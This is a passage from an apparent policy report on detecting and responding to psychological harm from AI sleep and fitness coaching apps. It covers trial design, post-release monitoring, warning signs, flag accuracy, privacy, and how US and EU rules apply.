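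Even trials that report harms may miss those caused by pursuing a target. In *Effectiveness of mHealth Interventions Aimed at Promoting Physical Activity*, 8 of 17 studies gave information on adverse events, and the most common were rashes and itching from the device. Participants will readily report an itchy wrist, but someone who has stopped seeing friends to protect a bedtime may not think of that as a side effect.

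Most researchers also wait for participants to bring up problems. *Invisible Harms, Visible Benefits* examined 309 studies of exercise programmes for people with neurodevelopmental disorders. Only 58 described any way of monitoring harm, and 44 of those relied mainly on participants to report it unprompted. Just one study looked for harm after the programme had ended.

The Australian trial shows how much difference asking can make. During the study, 37 participants complained that the headband was uncomfortable, but 67 did when a questionnaire at the end asked about the devices. The researchers asked about adverse effects at every contact, which is better than most, but they had no list of specific harms to ask about.

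A trial of a sleep assistant should ask both groups about a list of possible harms. It could ask whether, in the past two weeks, the person had gone to bed before feeling sleepy to raise a score, turned down plans to protect their sleep, checked their data during the night, or felt guilty about missing a target. People without the assistant will also say yes to some of these, so the difference between the groups is what the assistant may have caused.

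The team shouldn't ask participants about their sleep every day. *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health* warns that tracking symptoms can make people anxious about giving the wrong answer, more aware of their symptoms, and guilty when they miss an entry. Daily questions could produce some of the preoccupation the trial is trying to measure, and comparing the two groups wouldn't reveal this because both would answer the questions.

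## Monitoring a product in use and responding to harm

Even a well-designed trial can miss rare harm, and the assistant may behave differently after the trial because companies keep updating the models behind their products. The company that runs the assistant (the operator) therefore has to keep looking for harm after release.

### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

An operator can see several warning signs of harm in its own records. Each also has an innocent explanation, but the operator can often tell which applies by asking a well-chosen question.

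| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a score many times a day | The device is new, or the person opens the app for another reason | How would you feel about not looking until tomorrow? |
| Longer time in bed with no more sleep | The person is ill, or enjoys reading in bed | Do you go to bed before you feel sleepy, and if so, why? |
| Exercising through an injury | A physiotherapist prescribed the exercise | Did someone treating the injury recommend this? |
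| Eating fewer kinds of food | The person is tired of logging, or has found out about an allergy | Have you given up any food because of a number in the app? |
| Asking for the same reassurance again | The symptom has changed, or the first answer was unclear | What has changed since you last asked? |
| A rising score while the person feels worse | They have a new baby, a harder job or an illness | What else has changed, and what have you done to raise the score? |

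An operator that looked for users who spend longer in bed without more recorded sleep would miss anyone whose tracker recorded lying awake as sleep. It would do better to look for users who spend an hour longer in bed than they used to and don't say they feel more rested.

Food logs have a similar weakness, since someone bored with logging may enter the same sandwich every day. Repetitive entries are more worrying if the foods missing from the log have something in common, such as porridge, bananas and bread all disappearing soon after a glucose spike.

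Users mostly mention injuries and ask for reassurance in conversation, so an assistant can notice both where an ordinary tracker can't. If someone mentions a sprained ankle on Monday and goes running on Tuesday, the assistant has both facts. If they ask five nights in a row whether a resting heart rate of 58 is normal, another "yes" may reinforce the habit, and it's probably better to ask what has changed. A new symptom such as chest pain still needs a proper answer every time.

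The operator should judge the gap between the score and how someone feels over weeks, not on single mornings.

### Asking users, and showing some of them fewer numbers

Behaviour in an app is only indirect evidence of how someone is doing, so the operator should also ask users directly. The WHO-5 well-being questionnaire has five questions, which is short enough to send once a month, before the app shows that morning's score. But as in a trial, the answers can't show what effect the product has without a comparison group.

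The operator could create a comparison group by randomly choosing 5% of new users to see fewer numbers, such as a weekly average instead of a nightly score, while giving them the same coaching as everyone else. If users in this group are less likely to get worse than other new users, the extra numbers are probably doing harm.

A company can detect much smaller effects this way in a product in use than researchers can in a trial. Suppose 8% of people get worse with all the numbers and 7% with fewer. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 11,000 people in each group, which few trials have the budget to recruit. A product with a million new users would have 50,000 people in its 5% group, and only about a fifth of them would need to answer.

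Some people in this group will ask for their numbers back. The operator should agree, but keep counting them in their original group. Otherwise that group will gradually be left with people who never cared about the numbers. The operator should also tell everyone at sign-up that it runs such comparisons, and leave warnings about possible illness switched on for both groups.

### The privacy cost of inferring distress

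Looking for warning signs requires the company to make guesses about particular people, which the random comparison does not. To find users in distress, the company has to examine what they eat, when they wake and what they ask a chatbot. The resulting label, such as "possible eating disorder", is sensitive information that the user never supplied and that may be wrong. It could harm the user if an advertiser, an insurer or a partner who shares the phone saw it.

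American users have limited protection. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Eases Wellness Device Regulation, But Marketing Is Still Key* (2026) notes that many products that analyse sensitive biometric data now avoid FDA review if they make no explicit medical claims. HIPAA, the main American medical privacy law, generally covers doctors and insurers but not consumer apps. The National Sleep Foundation's position statement *Sleep Health and Consumer Technologies* (2025) advises users to understand how companies may use their data before they consent. This advice is reasonable, but agreeing to sleep tracking hardly means agreeing to inferences about one's mental health.

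An operator can reduce the intrusion on privacy by asking separately for permission, computing the flag on the user's phone, deleting it once the assistant has responded, and keeping it from advertising and sales teams. People who are hiding an eating disorder may be the most likely to refuse permission. Asking still seems better than screening secretly, which could lead users to stop mentioning injuries to their coach.

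### How often a flag is right

Suppose the operator combines the warning signs into a single flag that catches 80% of the users the product is harming (its sensitivity) and passes over 90% of the rest (its specificity). These figures are invented, and probably higher than a first attempt would achieve. Jahrami and colleagues found that 3% of all adults surveyed and 9% of tracker users met the strictest definition of orthosomnia they used, so the table shows the flag's results for 10,000 users at each rate.

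| | If 3% are harmed | If 9% are harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed users | 300 | 900 |
| Harmed users flagged | 240 | 720 |
| Unharmed users flagged | 970 | 910 |
| Share of flags that are right | 20% | 44% |
| Harmed users missed | 60 | 180 |

Most flags are wrong in both cases, because unharmed users are so much more common that the 10% who are wrongly flagged outnumber the 80% of harmed users who are correctly flagged. The share of correct flags could be even lower, because the rates of harm used here include people whose worry may have nothing to do with their tracker. If a product harms 1% of its users, only about 7% of its flags will be correct.

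Running the check often makes this worse. If it wrongly flags a random 10% of unharmed users each week, 72% of unharmed users will be flagged at least once within 12 weeks. In practice, it would probably flag many of the same people repeatedly, so the total would be smaller. An operator should still calculate the false-alarm rate over months rather than a single week.

A follow-up question helps. If the answer is as accurate as the flag and its mistakes are unrelated to the flag's, 66% of the people identified by both checks will be harmed users in the 3% case, and 86% in the 9% case. However, the two checks together would find only 64% of harmed users, and their mistakes are probably related. For example, someone who logs every meal for a harmless reason may also sound rigid about food when the assistant asks.

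When a flag is right 20% of the time, the response reaches four people who don't need it for every one who does, so it is worth triggering only if it helps a harmed user more than four times as much as it bothers an unharmed one. When the flag is right 44% of the time, the response has to help only about 1.3 times as much. Switching to weekly trends and asking how someone feels before showing the score should meet even the stricter threshold, because they barely inconvenience an unharmed user and are easy to reverse. Offering to drop a target probably meets it too, as long as the person can say no. Removing a number without asking, or telling someone that they may have an eating disorder, does not.

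This reasoning applies to statistical guesses. If a user sets a goal weight in the underweight range, or says they plan to run on a broken foot, the danger is already clear, and the assistant should immediately refuse to help with the target.

### Responses from mild to strong

Clinicians have given a fair amount of advice on orthosomnia, but hardly anyone has tested it in an app.

| Response | Support | When to use it |
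|---|---|---|
| Weekly trends instead of nightly scores | Expert advice; effect on worry untested | On a flag |
| Asking how the user feels before showing a number | Indirect support from sham-feedback experiments; untested in a product | On a flag |
| Dropping the target | Clinical advice; untested | Offer it on a flag |
| Hiding the metric | Clinical advice; one trial that points partly the other way | Offer it after a follow-up question |
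| Suggesting a break | Expert advice; untested | After a follow-up question |
| Referral to care | Good evidence for CBT-I; referral by an assistant untested | After a follow-up question, or at once if there is danger |

In April 2025, the World Sleep Society, an international body of sleep researchers and clinicians, advised clinicians to emphasise averages over several days instead of nightly readings, and to ask patients what they find helpful or worrying in their data (summarised in Landvatter and Baron, *Using consumer sleep trackers in clinical practice*). *Consumer-oriented (wearable) sleep technology* (Klier, Masur and Düking, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and similarly concluded that trackers are useful when people follow their readings over time, but that careless use risks misinterpretation.

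A weekly average also varies less by chance than a nightly score. If the nightly score moves up or down by about 8 points through chance alone, a seven-night average moves by only about 3. But averaging can't correct a tracker that counts lying awake as sleep every night. It is also unclear whether people worry less about a weekly figure. In the Australian insomnia trial by Spina and colleagues, 92% of the feedback group found the comparisons in their weekly reports helpful and 84% found the daily Fitbit data helpful, a difference of only four people.

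The review *Novel psychotherapies for insomnia* recommends that sleep diaries remain the first choice for monitoring treatment, because insomnia is a complaint about how people experience their sleep. As in a trial, a product should ask people about their sleep before showing them a score, because the score could influence their answer. But asking every morning might encourage people to look for signs of tiredness, so an occasional question about how yesterday went is probably safer.

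The American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises people to check their sleep data only in the morning, which an app can easily enforce by withholding the score until the person gets up. The Academy's advice not to obsess over the data is much less useful to someone who can't stop. The Academy also recommends focusing on a few metrics, including awakenings during the night, which is an odd choice given how much wakefulness trackers miss.

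Pham recommends discouraging people from spending extra time in bed after a bad reading and directing their attention to how they function during the day. A coach could do this by replacing the target "reach 85" with "get up at seven" and no longer suggesting earlier bedtimes. Patients in the HABIT trial improved while spending less time in bed, which indirectly supports this approach, but they had a nurse and a treatment plan.

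Pham also mentions two techniques from insomnia treatment. In stimulus control, people go to bed only when sleepy and get up if they can't sleep. In paradoxical intention, they try to stay awake, which removes the pressure to fall asleep. Both seem better suited to a clinician or a tested programme than to an automatic response, since most people who receive one will have nothing wrong with them.

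**Hiding the metric.** Pham suggests that some patients temporarily stop looking at nightly scores. The consumer organisation Which? quotes two specialists who go further. A sleep therapist tells clients to stop tracking altogether while they work on their insomnia, and the neurologist Guy Leschziner argues that people can respond to a low step count by going for a walk but can't simply decide to sleep more.

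The trial evidence is less favourable to hiding sleep data, since insomnia improved less in the Australian group whose data were hidden. But that group had small falls in anxiety (d = 0.42) and depression (d = 0.29) over the five weeks, and the other group did not. This only hints that hiding data helps with worry, because the groups' final anxiety scores didn't clearly differ and the groups also had different sessions with the trainee psychologist.

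There is also little reason to hide scores from everyone. Robson and colleagues found that one false bad score had no clear effect on the following nights of people who considered themselves good sleepers. It is probably best to offer to hide the score for a month and let users bring it back at any time.

The World Sleep Society advises people to avoid sleep tracking if it contributes to anxiety, according to Tom's Guide's *World Sleep Society officially backs sleep trackers*. But Advisory Board (2019) reports that Baron and her colleagues struggled to get patients to give up their trackers even when the data were wrong. If an app suggests a break from tracking, the users most likely to take it may therefore be those who hardly need one.

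An experiment might persuade users more than advice would. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *Staff Perspective* suggests that patients rate their sleep and daily functioning both with and without the device. A user could spend two weeks with it and two weeks without, repeat the cycle, and compare the ratings. If they felt better in both periods without it, they would have their own evidence to weigh against the score. Breaks also reduce usage, so the company should decide when to suggest them before anyone sees the effect on its usage figures.

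The American Academy of Sleep Medicine tells people who lie awake worrying about their sleep to step back and consult a professional. Its website for patients, Sleep Education, also recommends a consultation for people who are still tired after changing their habits. Both criteria are sensible because neither depends on a score. Someone who exercises through injury or is cutting out more and more foods may need an eating-disorder service instead of a sleep clinic. The assistant should stop setting exercise or calorie targets while they wait to be seen.

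*How do you make the best use of the sleep data*, from the National University of Singapore, questions whether tracker anxiety deserves this much attention, arguing that far more Singaporeans lie awake over grades, work and money than over their health goals. This is probably true, but a tracker could still harm a minority of its users.

### Hiding a real illness

Any response that shows people less data could also hide something they need to know. Tom's Guide notes that by the end of 2024 the FDA had cleared Apple and Samsung watches to identify people at risk of moderate to severe sleep apnoea, and that Withings received EU approval for the same function in early 2025. One of the three patients in the original orthosomnia report learned he had apnoea only because he took his tracker data to a doctor. If an operator hid everything from the 1,210 people flagged in the 3% case, and one in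 twenty had undiagnosed apnoea, about 60 people could miss a warning.

The operator can mostly avoid this by hiding the score and keeping the medical alerts. Someone who panics over a sleep score of 68 can still receive a warning about their breathing without seeing the score. Heart monitoring could work the same way. The watch would keep checking for irregular rhythms in the background, and the person and their doctor would agree how often to take an ECG.

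A mostly silent agent, like the one Lee and colleagues designed, can also miss illness. Someone with apnoea may sleep equally badly every night for years while their total hours look normal, so the agent might never alert them. An assistant therefore also needs some fixed checks, such as asking everyone a few times a year whether they snore and whether they wake up refreshed.

The NUS page advises seeking medical advice if sleep efficiency stays below about 85%, and warns against taking tracker readings at face value at that level. This rule is useful only for low readings. Trackers tend to overestimate sleep, so a reading of 92% doesn't mean that a tired person is well. Landvatter and Baron warn about such premature reassurance, which could delay treatment. The table above lists a good score in someone who feels terrible as a warning sign of metric anxiety, but it could equally be a sign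 of apnoea, depression or another illness. The assistant should therefore ask about symptoms before it suggests that the person worry less.

Healthier Sleep's *Wearable Sleep Tracker Recommendations for Consumers* suggests keeping a sleep journal alongside the tracker. The journal would be worth continuing during a break from the tracker, because it gives a doctor a record to look at if the tiredness turns out to have a physical cause.

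### Who has to watch

American regulators mostly leave this job to the company. The FDA's *General Wellness* policy, issued on 6 January 2026, covers low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. The FDA doesn't intend to check whether these products are medical devices or, if they are, whether they meet the rules for devices. Those rules include review before sale and reporting of injuries afterwards. The policy isn't binding, and it states that a product's inclusion doesn't show that it is safe or effective.

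The FDA policy's test of risk is almost entirely physical. A product fails if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses technology that could endanger people without specific controls, such as lasers or radiation. One example in the policy is software that records what people eat and alerts them, or a family member, to "unhealthy dietary activity". The FDA concludes that this technology poses no safety risk that requires specific controls, but it does not discuss users who have an eating disorder. In another example, the policy allows a sleep and exercise tracker to claim that it may help people live well with anxiety.

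Continuous glucose monitors and ECG devices remain outside the policy, so the FDA regulates them as medical devices. The policy generally covers sleep scores, step goals and calorie limits, which account for most of the psychological harm described so far.

The policy also restricts what a company can tell users about what it finds. A wellness product may say that seeing a healthcare professional could be helpful, but it may not name a disease, call a reading abnormal or include a clinical threshold. An app that said "You may have orthosomnia" or "Your sleep efficiency is below the clinical limit" could therefore lose its status as a wellness product. A vaguer message is also the right one when most flags are wrong, which limits the harm this restriction does.

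TechTarget reports that the FDA will keep monitoring wellness products through injury reports, complaints and market surveillance, and will act on evidence of harm. But if the agency doesn't require companies to report injuries, it will depend on users to report them, and users are unlikely to report a change such as starting to go to bed at half past eight.

The rules for AI coaches are less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* notes that the new policy doesn't specifically address products that use AI. On 18 August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices, including how to monitor it after release. Any resulting rules may not cover a coach that makes no medical claims.

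Some experts want more oversight. In *General Wellness or Medical Device*, Sullivan, Shlesinger and colleagues (2026) warn that the policy could create a two-tier system of digital health products. They propose that it cover informational risk, which would presumably include harm from misleading numbers. RAPS's *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices* describes two recent papers in JAMA that raise similar concerns. One seems to be the article by John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, that Henry discusses in *It's time to rethink how wellness apps, devices are regulated*. Henry also gives the case for restraint, that heavy regulation could hold back tools that help people live more healthily.

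The EU's Medical Device Regulation similarly doesn't treat software intended for lifestyle and wellbeing purposes as a medical device. European users do have stronger privacy rights. The GDPR gives health data special protection, so a company would usually need explicit consent before inferring that a user may have an eating disorder. The EU's AI Act also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban might apply to a coach that used the threat of a broken streak on someone with anorexia, but it doesn't require companies to look for accidental harm.

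Makers mostly offer advice and settings, such as Abbott's warning about eating disorders and Google's option to turn off its coach. Oura, which makes a sleep-tracking ring, has welcomed the World Sleep Society's recommendations as pragmatic guidance. These steps may help, but a company could not learn from any of them whether its users are getting worse.

Professional bodies haven't asked companies to watch for overreliance either. The National Sleep Foundation asks users to avoid relying too much on their trackers, but its requests to industry cover accuracy, honest claims and accessibility. That leaves the monitoring to the operator, which has the usage records and can ask its users questions, but loses money when they take a break. The monitoring staff should therefore not report to the team that works to keep users engaged, and the company should publish the results of its random comparison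 even when the group shown fewer numbers does better.
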